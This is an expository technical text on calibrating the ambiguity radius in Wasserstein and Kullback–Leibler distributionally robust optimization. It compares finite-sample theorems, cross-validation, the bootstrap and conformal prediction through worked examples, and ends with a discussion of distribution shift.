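A user with 100 observations may reasonably ask whether an asymptotic radius is large enough. Rui Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives bounds that hold for every N, and they concern the true cost directly. The main assumption is a transportation-information inequality: for some constant τ,

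$$W(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}\quad\text{for every } Q .$$

A distribution that is far from P in Wasserstein distance must therefore be far from it in likelihood. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the inequality holds for some τ exactly when E[exp(a|ξ|²)] is finite for some a > 0. Bounded and normal distributions satisfy this condition. It is stricter than the condition behind the coverage radius, which allowed any exponent above 1 in place of the 2.

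Take a single decision, fixed before seeing the data, whose cost changes by at most κ per unit of distance. If its average cost under some Q is lower than under P by κr, then Q is at least r away from P, and by the inequality its divergence from P is at least r²/τ. Large-deviation theory says that a sample whose average cost is that low has probability at most exp(−Nr²/τ). Setting this equal to β gives

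$$\mathbb{E}_P[h(x,\xi)]\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(x,\xi_i)+\kappa(x)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\log(1/\beta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − β. The last term is the DRO penalty with a radius of order N^(−1/2), and m does not appear in it. For a normal distribution with unit variances, τ = 2 in every dimension. With N = 100 and β = 5% the radius is 0.24, compared with the 0.16 that an exact calculation gives for a fixed decision in the ten-dimensional example.

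But the chosen decision depends on the data, so the bound must hold for all decisions at once. Gao covers the set of decisions with a grid of spacing about 1/N, applies the bound at each grid point, and adds up the failure probabilities. This adds the logarithm of the number of grid points, roughly m·log N, to log(1/β), so the radius becomes of order √(m/N), up to logarithmic factors. Each decision also differs slightly from its nearest grid point, so the guarantee is that the true cost is at most the certificate plus a remainder of order 1/N.

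For the ten-dimensional example, with decisions of length up to 2, Gao's formula gives a radius of 1.18 at N = 100. This is barely below the lower limit for coverage, and DRO would still take no position in more than nine samples out of ten. The remainder is about 0.17, compared with a best achievable cost of only −0.5. At N = 10,000, the radius falls to 0.15 and the remainder to 0.002, while no ball with a radius below 0.83 can contain P.

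Gao also gives a sharper argument, which bounds sampling error separately within groups of decisions of similar steepness. For linear prediction, the resulting radius does not depend explicitly on m. But its formula includes C = log E[exp(a|X|²)], which is proportional to m when the predictors are m independent standard normals. So the radius is free of dimension only if the typical size of the predictor vector stays bounded as m grows.

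In some problems an analyst can absorb the remainder by enlarging the radius. In linear prediction, if the coefficient vector has length at least c, adding the remainder divided by c to the radius makes the certificate a true upper bound. For a newsvendor whose order is a linear function of observed features, the usual penalty formula fails because demand cannot be negative. Gao still obtains a guarantee by multiplying the radius by the ratio of the larger unit cost to the smaller, so the radius is nine times as large if a lost sale costs nine times as much as an unsold item.

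### Exact upper bounds

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's theorem offered a certificate without a remainder. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, recovered such an exact upper bound at a radius of order N^(−1/2). According to Le and Malick, this result assumes differentiable losses, a convex sample space, squared Euclidean transport costs and a strong structural condition on the family of losses.

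Le and Malick drop these assumptions. They assume instead that the set of outcomes is closed and bounded, the losses are continuous, and the family of losses is not too complex. These conditions allow neural networks with non-differentiable activations but exclude the normal distribution of the running example. Let ρ be the limit on average transport cost. If ρ exceeds c/√N and N is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − β, the certificate is at least the true expected cost for every loss in the family simultaneously, with no remainder term. Le and Malick also bound the certificate from above, which limits how conservative it can be.

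The constant is explicit:

$$c=48\Big(M+\frac1\lambda\Big)\Big(I+\frac2\lambda\Big)+\frac{2M}{\lambda}\sqrt{2\log\frac2\beta}.$$

M is the largest absolute loss, I measures the complexity of the family, and λ is a positive constant that depends on the geometry of the ball. If all three are 1 and β is 5%, then c is about 293, and the theorem applies only when N exceeds 2.6 million divided by the square of the critical radius. The critical radius is the radius above which some certificates become vacuous. These inputs are arbitrary, but plausible changes to them would not make the formula practical for a few hundred observations.

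The rate also depends on whether the radius is measured as a distance or a transport cost. Le and Malick's ρ limits transport cost, which may be a power of distance. If the cost is distance, then ε = ρ and the threshold falls as N^(−1/2). If it is squared distance, then ε = √ρ and the threshold falls only as N^(−1/4), so halving the radius takes sixteen times as much data. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy also use squared distance for least squares, but their squared radius falls as 1/N, so the radius falls as N^(−1/2). Two papers can therefore both report a rate of N^(−1/2) even though their recommended radii, measured as distances, shrink at different speeds.

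### Calibrating a Kullback–Leibler ball

Giving up coverage also rescues the Kullback–Leibler ball, which can never contain a continuous source distribution. Consider the version whose members only reweight the observed points. For a small radius ε, the worst-case expected cost of a decision is approximately

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(x,\xi_i)+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;s(x),$$

where s(x) is the standard deviation of the cost in the sample. The central limit theorem gives an approximate upper confidence limit of the same form, with z/√N in place of √(2ε), where z is the 1 − β quantile of the standard normal distribution. The two agree when

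$$\varepsilon=\frac{z^2}{2N}.$$

For N = 100 and β = 5%, this radius is 0.0135, and the certificate for a fixed decision is valid in about 95% of samples. A divergence radius that shrinks as 1/N is equivalent to a Wasserstein radius that shrinks as N^(−1/2), because the divergence behaves like a squared distance.

As before, a decision chosen on the data needs a larger radius than one fixed in advance. Gao credits Henry Lam with finding the radius of a divergence ball that recovers the best statistical guarantee. A profile argument is also available here. It is older than the method of Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, who modelled theirs on empirical likelihood, which reweights the data in the same way. The limiting distribution here is typically chi-squared, with no unknown parameters to estimate. For the ten-dimensional example, the profile radius is 0.092, which is the 95% quantile of a chi-squared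 variable with ten degrees of freedom, divided by 2N.

### Radii that minimize error

None of the radii so far is chosen for low expected cost, as cross-validation's is. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler, 2022) does this for linear regression. It assumes independent normal predictors with variance 1/m, where m is the number of coefficients, and sets ε = ε₀/√N, where N is the sample size. As m and N grow at a fixed ratio, the squared error of the robust coefficients, divided by m, converges to a fixed number. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, this limit can be computed by solving a minimax problem in four scalar variables, whatever the size of the regression.

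Repeating the calculation for different values of ε₀ gives the whole error curve, and the analyst picks the radius at its lowest point. In this setting, the expected squared prediction error on fresh data equals the noise variance plus the squared coefficient error divided by m. Cross-validation with squared loss would therefore select the same radius if it had unlimited validation data.

Aolaritei and colleagues checked the curve against simulations with m/N = 0.8 and about a tenth of the true coefficients non-zero. With as few as 500 coefficients, the simulated errors had roughly the same minimum as the theoretical curve, and the curve remained accurate when the predictors were Bernoulli or Poisson variables. They did not compare the formula with cross-validation, which they consider very demanding or even prohibitive at such sizes. To use the formula, an analyst would still have to estimate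 two of its inputs, the noise distribution and the average squared size of the true coefficients.

When the dimension is fixed, the radius with the lowest expected cost can fall much faster than N^(−1/2). In the ten-dimensional example, this radius is about (m − 1)/N, which is 0.09 at N = 100 and 0.0009 at N = 10,000. Shortening the sample mean by ε reduces its mean squared error by an amount of order ε/N but adds ε² to it, so the best ε is of order 1/N.

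When estimating a precision matrix, the inverse of a covariance matrix, the best radius also shrinks faster with the sample size N than the radius needed to contain the source distribution. The one-dimensional case illustrates this. Suppose ξ is normal with mean zero and unknown standard deviation σ, and let s be the root mean square of the sample. Among normal distributions with mean zero, the type-2 Wasserstein distance, which is based on squared movements, is the difference between standard deviations. The worst case in a ball of radius ε therefore has standard deviation s + ε, and the robust estimate of the precision is 1/(s + ε)². A second-order expansion shows that a radius of about 1.5σ/N minimizes the expected negative log-likelihood. The radius that contains the source distribution with 95% probability is about 1.39σ/√N. At N = 100, these radii are 0.015σ and 0.139σ.

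This is consistent with the N^(−1/2) scaling of Aolaritei and colleagues, because they let the dimension grow. If m/N stays at 0.8 in the example with the normal mean, the best radius settles near 0.60 and the profile radius near 0.89, so the two differ by a constant factor. With few dimensions and plentiful data, that factor keeps growing.

### A reference scale from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which turns past errors into prediction sets, offers another way to judge the size of a correction for sampling error. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares the two methods on the same task. Each uses a set of calibration scores to find a threshold that a new score will fall below with, say, 90% probability, and aims for 95% confidence that the threshold achieves this.

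With 100 scores, the natural estimate of the 90% quantile is the 90th smallest score, but it is too low about half the time. Conformal prediction corrects this by using a higher quantile level. A binomial calculation shows that the 96th smallest score is at least as large as the true 90% quantile with more than 95% probability, for any continuous distribution of the scores. DRO instead keeps the 90% level and increases the estimate by an amount that depends on the radius. The conformal correction has a closed form that does not depend on the unknown distribution, whereas the certified radius depends on features of that distribution.

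The gap between the 90th and 96th scores therefore suggests a scale for DRO's correction. The gap averages 0.06 if the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, but 0.85 if they are exponential with mean 1, because exponential scores are sparse in the upper tail. If DRO's correction equals the gap, the two thresholds coincide and the conformal guarantee applies to both. This does not certify the ball, because a certified DRO radius also guarantees the coverage level under every other distribution in the ambiguity set, and the conformal argument does not cover those. The paper notes that conformal prediction can overshoot where scores are sparse, so the gap may also be larger than a well-chosen radius would require.

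### How far the theorems support cross-validated radii

The theorems do weaken one objection to cross-validation, that any radius far below the coverage radius must be unsafe. It does not follow that the radius chosen by cross-validation gives valid certificates. The running example allows a comparison at two sample sizes:

| Radius in the ten-dimensional example | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
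| Lower limit for coverage | 1.31 | 0.83 |
| Gao's bound for all decisions, before the remainder | 1.18 | 0.15 |
| Profile radius, 95% | 0.43 | 0.043 |
| Certificate valid with 95% probability | 0.25 | 0.017 |
| Lowest expected cost | 0.09 | 0.0009 |

Three of these radii shrink at about N^(−1/2), but their constants, which determine the decision, differ so much that at N = 10,000 the largest of the three is nine times the smallest. The profile radius of 0.43 gives an average expected cost of about −0.40 at N = 100, which is worse than the −0.45 of SAA. For low expected cost, an analyst in this example would do better to ignore the theory than to use any of its radii. As N grows, the radius that cross-validation ideally targets becomes a smaller fraction of the others, so a radius tuned for cost becomes less suitable for producing valid certificates.

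The theorems of Gao and of Le and Malick hold for a radius fixed in advance, not one selected using the data. If a theorem validates the certificates of all decisions at some radius ε_N, they are also valid at any larger radius, even one chosen from the data, because the worst-case expected loss of a decision cannot fall as the ball grows. But cross-validation usually selects a radius smaller than ε_N, for which the theorem gives no assurance.

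A radius that depends on the data can still be justified. The plug-in version of profile inference estimates its radius from the sample, and Blanchet, Kang and Murthy justify it by showing that a consistent estimate of b* leaves the limiting distribution unchanged. A similar argument for cross-validation would need to show that the selected radius converges to a suitable value. The two funds show why an analyst should not assume that it does.

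An analyst who wants both a tuned decision and a valid bound can reserve n observations for the bound and use them for neither fitting nor tuning. Let s be the standard deviation of the final decision's cost on these observations. Its average cost on them, plus z·s/√n, is then an approximate upper confidence limit on its true expected cost, whatever the radius. This leaves less data for choosing the decision, and refitting on all the data afterwards would produce a different decision, to which the bound does not apply.

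## Simulations in which training and test data share a distribution

Anyone who runs a simulation knows the distribution P that generates the data and can calculate the true expected cost of every decision, which is impossible with real data. In the simulations below, the test data also come from P, so only sampling error can make a decision's true expected cost exceed its estimate.

### A portfolio of ten assets

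Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested several ways of choosing the radius for an investor who splits money among ten assets without short-selling. The return on asset i is the sum of two normally distributed parts. One is a market factor common to all assets, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2%. The other is specific to the asset, with mean 3i% and a standard deviation of 2.5i%. Asset 10 therefore has the highest expected return, 30%, and the highest risk. The investor minimizes the expected loss plus ten times the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which here is the average loss in the worst 20% of cases.

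Distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the ten returns. Since the returns are unbounded, the regularization formula applies, and DRO minimizes

$$\text{(objective on the sample)}\;+\;51\,\varepsilon\,\max_i x_i .$$

The factor 51 is 1 + 10/0.2, the weight of a loss that falls in the worst 20% of cases. The maximum appears because a given change in returns raises the loss most when it affects the asset with the largest portfolio weight. The radius therefore affects the portfolio only by discouraging concentration.

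Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn drew 200 training samples of each size N = 30, 300 and 3,000 and solved the portfolio problem for a range of radii ε. The average true cost fell as ε increased to a critical radius, then rose. Reliability never fell as ε increased. It climbed steeply towards 1 near the same critical radius, and once it had reached 1, increasing ε further only raised the average true cost.

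Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove it. It fails in the ten-dimensional example from the previous sections, where reliability is only about one half at the radius with the lowest cost. An analyst who tunes the radius for cost therefore cannot assume that the resulting certificate is almost valid.

They then chose the radius from the data, using either a holdout (80% training, 20% validation) or five-fold cross-validation. Their benchmark was an oracle that used 200,000 extra observations to find the best radius for each training sample. They compared the resulting portfolios with SAA and with another form of DRO, whose ambiguity set contains the distributions that pass a goodness-of-fit test.

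With the holdout, Wasserstein DRO tended to have a lower true cost than either of the other methods. SAA underestimated its own cost, especially in small samples, while the certificates of both DRO methods were conservative. Five-fold cross-validation lowered the true cost slightly further and raised reliability considerably, but took five times the computation. Tuning for cost could still reduce reliability, even with the oracle's radius.

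The bootstrap, by contrast, looks for the smallest radius with a valid certificate, and it made DRO's reliability noticeably exceed the targets of 90% and 75%. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also gave SAA a certificate by adding a constant, calibrated in a similar way, to its estimated cost. The reliability of SAA then came close to the target, so an investor who only wants a valid bound on cost can get one without DRO.

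### What a coverage radius would do to the portfolio

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn discuss the coverage radius but do not use it in this experiment. The following calculation, which is original to this text, estimates its effect, taking the stated spreads of the returns as standard deviations.

As in the ten-dimensional example, a ball can contain P only if its radius is at least the average distance from a fresh draw to the nearest observation. The density of the returns is at most about 209,000, and the points within distance r of an observation have volume (2r)¹⁰/10!. A fresh draw therefore lands within r of one of the N observations with probability at most 59Nr¹⁰. Integrating as before gives a lower bound of (10/11)·(59N)^(−1/10) on any coverage radius.

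A radius of that size makes the portfolio equally weighted. If an investor starts from equal weights, sells some of the least attractive asset, asset 1, and spreads the proceeds over the other nine, each unit sold lowers the objective under P by 0.96 but raises the penalty by 51ε/9. The trade is therefore worthwhile only if ε is below 0.17. Above that radius, no other change is worthwhile either. Sampling error moves the threshold somewhat, but not enough to matter at the radii below.

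| Observations | Lower limit for any coverage radius | True cost of the robust portfolio | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.43 | −1.07 | about 1.1 |
| 300 | 0.34 | −1.07 | about 0.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.27 | −1.07 | about 0.3 |

The lowest achievable cost is −1.35, which requires holding only assets 5 to 10. That portfolio has an expected return of 23%, compared with 16.5% for equal weights. SAA and the tuned versions of DRO approach this optimum as N grows. With a coverage radius, the investor would hold equal weights until N exceeded 300,000, and the certificate would be far above the true cost. In this problem the tuned radius is much smaller and, with ample data, clearly better.

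### Why five folds do better than one holdout set

The ten-dimensional example explains why cross-validation improved on the holdout in the portfolio study. In that example the best decision is the unknown mean μ, and DRO shortens the sample mean by ε. Suppose the analyst trains on 80 of the 100 observations and validates on the other 20. Let ξ̄_T and ξ̄_V be the means of the two parts, and u the direction of ξ̄_T. A decision of length t in that direction has a validation cost of −t(u·ξ̄_V) + ½t², which is lowest at t = u·ξ̄_V. If any radius is available, the holdout therefore selects

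$$\varepsilon=\max\{0,\ u\cdot(\bar\xi_T-\bar\xi_V)\}.$$

In any fixed direction, the difference between the training and holdout means has a standard deviation of √(1/80 + 1/20) = 0.25, nearly three times the best radius of 0.09. The radius selected on the holdout is zero in about a third of samples and averages 0.16.

In five-fold cross-validation with pooled losses, the selected radius is the average over the folds of u_k·(ξ̄₋ₖ − ξ̄ₖ), where ξ̄ₖ is the mean of fold k, ξ̄₋ₖ is the mean of the other observations, and u_k is the direction of ξ̄₋ₖ. Each observation belongs to one validation fold and four training sets, so most of the noise cancels. The radius averages 0.11, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. It is slightly too large because each scored decision is fitted to 80 observations, for which the best radius is larger than for the full 100. Reducing the radius a little before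 refitting could correct for this.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's version of cross-validation finds the best radius in each fold and averages the five radii. Less of the noise cancels, because the radius is set to zero in any fold where a negative value would be best. The selected radius again has a mean of 0.16, but it varies much less than the radius selected by holdout.

| Rule (N = 100) | Average radius | Standard deviation of the radius | Average expected cost | Reliability |
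|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0 | 0 | −0.450 | about 18% |
| Holdout, decision from 80 observations | 0.16 | 0.18 | −0.434 | about 58% |
| Five folds, pooled losses | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.453 | about 58% |
| Five folds, average of five radii | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.450 | about 77% |
| Best fixed radius | 0.09 | 0 | −0.454 | about half |

These figures rest on normal approximations, but the differences between the rules are clear. Replacing the holdout radius with the average of five radii lowers the cost and raises reliability, as in the portfolio study. Reliability rises because the average is seldom near zero, where the certificate usually fails. The holdout does worse than SAA, mostly because it gives up 20 observations (SAA on 80 observations would have a cost of −0.4375) and slightly because its radius is noisy. Cross-validation with pooled losses achieves nearly all the available gain, but that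 gain is small and the certificate still fails in about two in five samples.

The gain is also too small for an analyst to detect in a single dataset. The decisions at ε = 0 and ε = 0.09 differ in expected cost by 0.004. The difference between their costs on a single observation has a standard deviation of 0.09, so its average over 100 observations has a standard error of 0.009. With 20 held-out observations, the standard error is 0.02, five times the difference in expected cost.

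### How fast the selected radii shrink

In the portfolio study, the radii from the oracle, the holdout, cross-validation and the bootstrap all shrank at about N^(−1/2) when averaged over the 200 samples. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that the rate of the coverage radius is too pessimistic in practice. They also argue that if only one decision is feasible, a radius that shrinks faster than N^(−1/2) would not make the certificate converge any faster, because by the central limit theorem the decision's average cost on the sample differs from its true cost by an amount of order N^(−1/2).

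For radii tuned for cost, this result is compatible with the ten-dimensional example, where the best fixed radius is of order 1/N. The study reports an average of radii that the oracle picks separately for each sample. In the example, the best radius for a given sample is u·(ξ̄ − μ), or zero if that is negative, where ξ̄ is the mean of all N observations and u is now the direction of ξ̄. These radii average 0.097 at N = 100, close to the best fixed radius. At N = 10,000 they average 0.0045, five times the best fixed radius of 0.0009. In large samples, u·(ξ̄ − μ) is negative almost half the time, and then SAA gives the best decision. The positive values are of order N^(−1/2), so the average is too. An average radius that shrinks at N^(−1/2) is therefore no evidence that an analyst should shrink a fixed radius at that rate.

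*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* reports a similar result for quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of a response, such as the level that it stays below 90% of the time. Its experiment had 30 predictors, between 10 and 10,000 training observations, and 100 trials for each sample size, with 10,000 test observations to approximate the true loss. The cross-validated radius, the radius with the lowest test loss and the smallest radius with 95% reliability all shrank at a rate of about N^(−1/2). The first two are again averages of radii chosen separately in each trial. The smallest candidate radius was 0.001, so ordinary quantile regression, which has a radius of zero, was not an option.

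The paper also proves that a radius of order N^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, makes the certificate valid, but its experiment does not use the formula for this radius. One term in the formula is at least 360·√32/√N, which is about 20 at N = 10,000, while the largest candidate radius in the experiment was 2. If the predictors are independent with unit variance, a radius of 20 would shrink the regression coefficients to at most about 3% of their true values. A theoretical radius with the right rate can therefore be as useless in practice as a coverage radius.

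Another experiment in the paper sets the radius in proportion to N^(−1/2) without tuning. All the versions of DRO had a lower test loss than ordinary quantile regression, particularly in small samples. The weakest version combined the ordinary Wasserstein distance with a norm that measures a movement by its largest component. In small samples, its loss was close to that of a model that ignores the predictors. The same ε defines a much larger ball under this norm, because all the predictors can move by ε at once. Testing on held-out data can reveal that the radius is too large for the norm, which is not possible from the N^(−1/2) rate alone.

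### Tail events in small validation sets

Some decisions depend mainly on rare outcomes, which a small validation set may not contain. If lost sales cost a newsvendor enough, the best order covers demand 95% of the time. The probability that none of 20 validation observations exceeds that order is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. When none does, every unit ordered above the largest validation demand goes unsold in validation, so validation favours an order that is too low. With five folds of 20, this happens in about a third of the folds. Pooling the losses across folds helps, because all 100 observations are below the best order in fewer than 1% of samples, but averaging the radii selected in the separate folds does not remove the problem.

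The portfolio study has the same difficulty at its smallest sample size. With N = 30, the holdout leaves six observations for validation, so the CVaR, which averages the worst 20% of losses, is estimated from 1.2 observations. The CVaR has ten times the weight of the expected loss in the objective, so the choice of radius depends mostly on one or two returns.

Chance-constrained programs need a different validation criterion. They limit the probability of a failure, such as a power shortage, and minimize a cost that is known in advance. A larger radius makes the constraint stricter and can never lower this cost, so choosing the radius with the lowest cost would always lead to ε = 0. The analyst should instead choose the smallest radius whose decision fails rarely enough on held-out data. Verifying a low failure rate requires many observations. If 20 held-out observations contain no failures,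 the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 14%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 observations without a failure.

### Selecting the radius for a valid certificate

The bootstrap is one way to target reliability directly, and Xu and Burer (2017), in *A Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Bound on the Expected Optimal Value*, use another. They consider linear programs, some with yes-or-no variables, whose objective coefficients are random. The user solves the program after seeing the coefficients, and wants an upper bound on the average optimal value. No decision depends on the radius here, so only the validity and tightness of the bound matter. Their procedure is as follows:

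1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a validation set, and repeat this 100 times.
2. For each candidate radius, compute the worst-case bound on each training set.
3. Solve the program for every observation in the corresponding validation set and average the optimal values.
4. Record the share of the 100 divisions in which the bound is at least as high as the validation average.
5. Choose a radius for which this share reaches the target.

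In one test, the optimal value was the largest of three correlated lognormal variables. Xu and Burer set a target of 90% and ran 100 trials, each with a different lognormal distribution, at eight sample sizes from 10 to 1,280. They checked each bound against an average over 100,000 fresh observations. The bound was valid in every trial for samples of up to 80, and in 97% or 98% of trials for larger samples.

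The reliability is well above the target, as it was with the bootstrap, and in this test much of the excess has a simple cause. The worst case is to raise the largest of the three variables by ε in every observation, so the bound is the sample average plus ε, apart from any slack in the numerical approximation. If s is the standard deviation of the optimal value, a bound with 90% reliability needs ε = 1.28s/√N. But the procedure compares the bound with a validation average, which is itself noisy. The difference between the training and validation averages has a standard deviation of

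$$s\sqrt{\frac1{N_T}+\frac1{N_V}}\ \ge\ \frac{2s}{\sqrt N},$$

where N_T and N_V are the sizes of the two parts. The procedure therefore selects a radius of at least 2.56s/√N, for which the normal approximation gives a reliability above 99%. A user who wants 90% could choose a lower target or correct for the noise in the validation average.

The same effect applies to the bootstrap, because each of its validation sets contains only about a third of the observations. By a similar calculation, the radius for a fixed decision is about 2.2 times too large. This effect cannot fully explain the portfolio results, since SAA with a calibrated constant came close to its target. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that the dependence between resamples may also bias the radius.

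Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also select the radius by whether the certificate holds instead of by validation loss. Their method starts from a fitted predictive model, uses calibration data to find where the model puts too much or too little probability, and changes the centre and shape of the ball accordingly. In their synthetic experiments, a procurement decision z between 0 and 1 costs z plus 20 times any shortage. They divide 500 validation outcomes into 50 batches of ten and choose the smallest radius whose certificate is at least the average loss in 90% of the batches.

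This criterion is stricter than covering the expected cost. In one of their settings, about 8% of outcomes come from a cluster near 0.84, while the rest are centred at 0.33. The best order has an expected cost of about 0.86, but its average cost over a batch of ten outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.055. A certificate that covers 90% of batches must therefore be about 0.93, even if the analyst knows the distribution. Zhou and colleagues distinguish covering a batch average from covering the expected cost and from containing the distribution.

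In the three settings where the data keep the same distribution but the Gaussian predictive model has the wrong form, Zhou and colleagues' method had lower expected regret (cost above the best achievable) than Wasserstein DRO around a refitted model. The advantage was greatest in the setting with the rare cluster. But they used the same rule to choose the radius for every method that has one, so these results support the new shape of the ball, not the rule for choosing its size.

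### Problems in which the radius barely affects the decision

With the ordinary Wasserstein distance and unbounded demand, the newsvendor's order is the same for every radius ε. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest this may be why SAA performs surprisingly well in such problems. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* identifies the same defect in an earlier method, which fits a regression by least squares and then applies DRO to a quantile of the residuals. The estimated quantile equals the sample quantile at every radius.

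The result depends on the choice of distance. With the type-2 distance, based on squared movements, a newsvendor who wants to cover demand with probability α orders the sample quantile plus

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}-\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\right).$$

For α = 0.9, the correction is 1.33ε. It has the same form as in Scarf's 1958 solution, with ε in place of the standard deviation of demand. The order now varies with ε, so cross-validation has different orders to compare. The example also shows that DRO is not always equivalent to a penalty on the coefficients, since a penalty would leave the order unchanged. In simulations of quantile regression with 50 and 100 observations, DRO with this additional shift had lower test losses than penalized regression at comparable settings.

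Bounded demand has a different effect. Let each unit ordered cost c_p and each unit of shortage c_s, let b be the highest possible demand, and let v₀ be the lowest average cost on the data. Zhou and colleagues prove that the optimal worst-case cost under the ordinary Wasserstein distance is

$$\min\{v_0+c_s\,\varepsilon,\ c_p\,b\}.$$

As long as the first term is smaller, DRO orders the same amount as SAA. Beyond that point, DRO orders the maximum b, which rules out any shortage. Cross-validation can therefore choose between only two decisions, however many radii it tests.

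A coverage radius can do worse than SAA even in one dimension, where the curse of dimensionality plays no part. With the procurement costs of 1 and 20, and demand taken from another of the synthetic settings (approximately normal with mean 0.43 and standard deviation 0.145), the lowest expected cost is 0.73, so the switch to the maximum order occurs at a radius of about 0.014. With 100 observations, the Wasserstein distance between the data and the distribution that generated them averages about 0.019. A radius large enough to cover that distribution with high probability would therefore lead to the maximum order, at a cost of 1, compared with an expected cost of about 0.74 for SAA.

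### When a larger radius gives a better decision

In all the examples so far, the decision at a coverage radius has been poor because it ignored useful information in the data, but the same decision can sometimes be the best one. If the ten assets all had the same distribution of returns, equal weights would be the best portfolio. Any tuned radius that gave unequal weights would be too small, and a coverage radius would give the best portfolio without tuning.

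In the ten-dimensional example, a coverage radius beats SAA only when the signal is weak. At that radius, DRO almost always chooses x = 0, which has an expected cost of zero. SAA's expected cost is ½(m/N − |μ|²), where m is the dimension, so x = 0 is the better decision when |μ|² is below m/N. With m = 10 and N = 100, the mean vector must be shorter than 0.32. In the worked example its length is 1, which favours small radii.

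Cross-validation can adapt to the weaker signal. When μ is zero, five-fold cross-validation with pooled losses selects a radius of about 0.34 on average, compared with 0.11 when μ has length 1. It takes no position in roughly two thirds of samples and only a small one in most of the others. Its expected cost is a few thousandths above zero, whereas SAA's is 0.05. The coverage radius is therefore only slightly better than cross-validation when μ is zero, but its expected cost is about 0.45 higher when μ has length 1.

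These results favour cross-validation with pooled losses over both a coverage radius and a single holdout when the goal is low expected cost on new data from the same source. The advantage over SAA is less general. It can be negligible in large samples, and it is zero when the radius does not affect the decision. The results also do not extend to certificates, which can need a much larger radius.

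## What validation data from the same distribution can reveal about shift

Cross-validation did well in these simulations because the held-out observations came from the same distribution as the test data. When the target distribution P′ differs from the source distribution P, we can still use held-out observations from P to estimate the loss under P. But without an assumption linking P′ to P, they provide no information about which radius is best under P′.

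### One source and two targets

A rule for selecting the radius takes the N training observations, perhaps with a random division into folds, and returns a number. The probability of each possible result therefore depends only on P and N. Suppose two problems have the same source P but different targets. The rule selects each radius with the same probability in both, even if the best radius is zero for one target and large for the other. More source data would not help, because they only allow a more precise estimate of P, which is the same in both problems. Source data therefore do not identify the best radius under the target.

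The argument applies to all in-distribution validation, including a single holdout set, five-fold cross-validation and the bootstrap. It also applies to rules that select the radius by checking whether the certificate holds, such as the rule from Zhou and colleagues, whenever the validation outcomes come from the source. A certificate that holds in 90% of source batches may fail in most target batches.

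*Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, 2021) describes learning from training data alone as generally hopeless when the shift is arbitrary and unknown. One of its examples is a model for diagnosing heart disease whose training sample contains too many elderly men. The patients' records don't show how the general population differs from the sample, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge that the population's average age is between 40 and 45.

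Even a learner with some data from the target distribution may fail to predict well on it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews impossibility results for learners who have labelled source data but only unlabelled target data. A common assumption is covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Learners can fail under this assumption even when some predictor has a low error under both distributions.

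An analyst can also divide the source data so that the validation set differs in distribution from the training set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) orders the samples in each group along a single axis, holds out the two extreme fifths in turn, and selects the radius with the best accuracy on minority groups. This approach assumes that the shift in deployment will resemble differences within the source data, which the same data cannot confirm.

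### The same test for theoretical radii

Theoretical radii also fail this test. The formulas for the coverage radius and the profile radius do not contain the target, so each gives the same radius for every target.

In their review, Blanchet and colleagues call it natural for the radius to shrink to zero as N grows when the aim is to prevent overfitting. They argue that if the decision must also withstand an unknown shift, the choice of radius is not purely statistical and depends on the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that DRO with a vanishing radius addresses overfitting rather than sizeable shifts.

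The coverage theorem extends easily to shifts. If P′ lies within a distance δ of P, then by the triangle inequality a ball of radius ε_N(β) + δ contains P′ whenever the ball of radius ε_N(β) contains P. The certificate is therefore valid under P′ with probability at least 1 − β. But the theorem gives only ε_N(β), so the user must supply δ.

Other theorems allow the radius to stay fixed as N grows. Li and colleagues note that a theorem by Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick is one example. Blanchet and colleagues describe results of this kind in which the DRO decision converges to the one DRO would give at the same radius if P were known. Source data can therefore determine the robust decision for a given radius, but not the radius itself.

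A large coverage radius may still protect against shift. In the ten-dimensional example with 100 observations, a coverage radius almost always leads to x = 0, which costs nothing under any target. But the size of this protection depends on quantities unrelated to the shift, such as sample size and dimension. The radius must be at least 1.31 with 100 observations, but only 0.40 with 14 million. Of two firms facing the same shift, the one with the longer record would therefore get less protection. In one dimension the radius shrinks much faster as observations are added, so the protection would disappear much sooner.

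The exception is a radius so large that the ball contains every possible distribution. The certificate is then valid for any target distribution, but the data no longer influence the decision.

### Shifts in different directions

The ten-dimensional example shows what a radius can gain or lose under shift. Suppose data are so plentiful that the sample mean equals the source mean μ, which has length 1. DRO then chooses x = (1 − ε)μ. If the target has mean ν and the same variances, the expected cost is

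$$-(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu\cdot\nu+\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)^2 .$$

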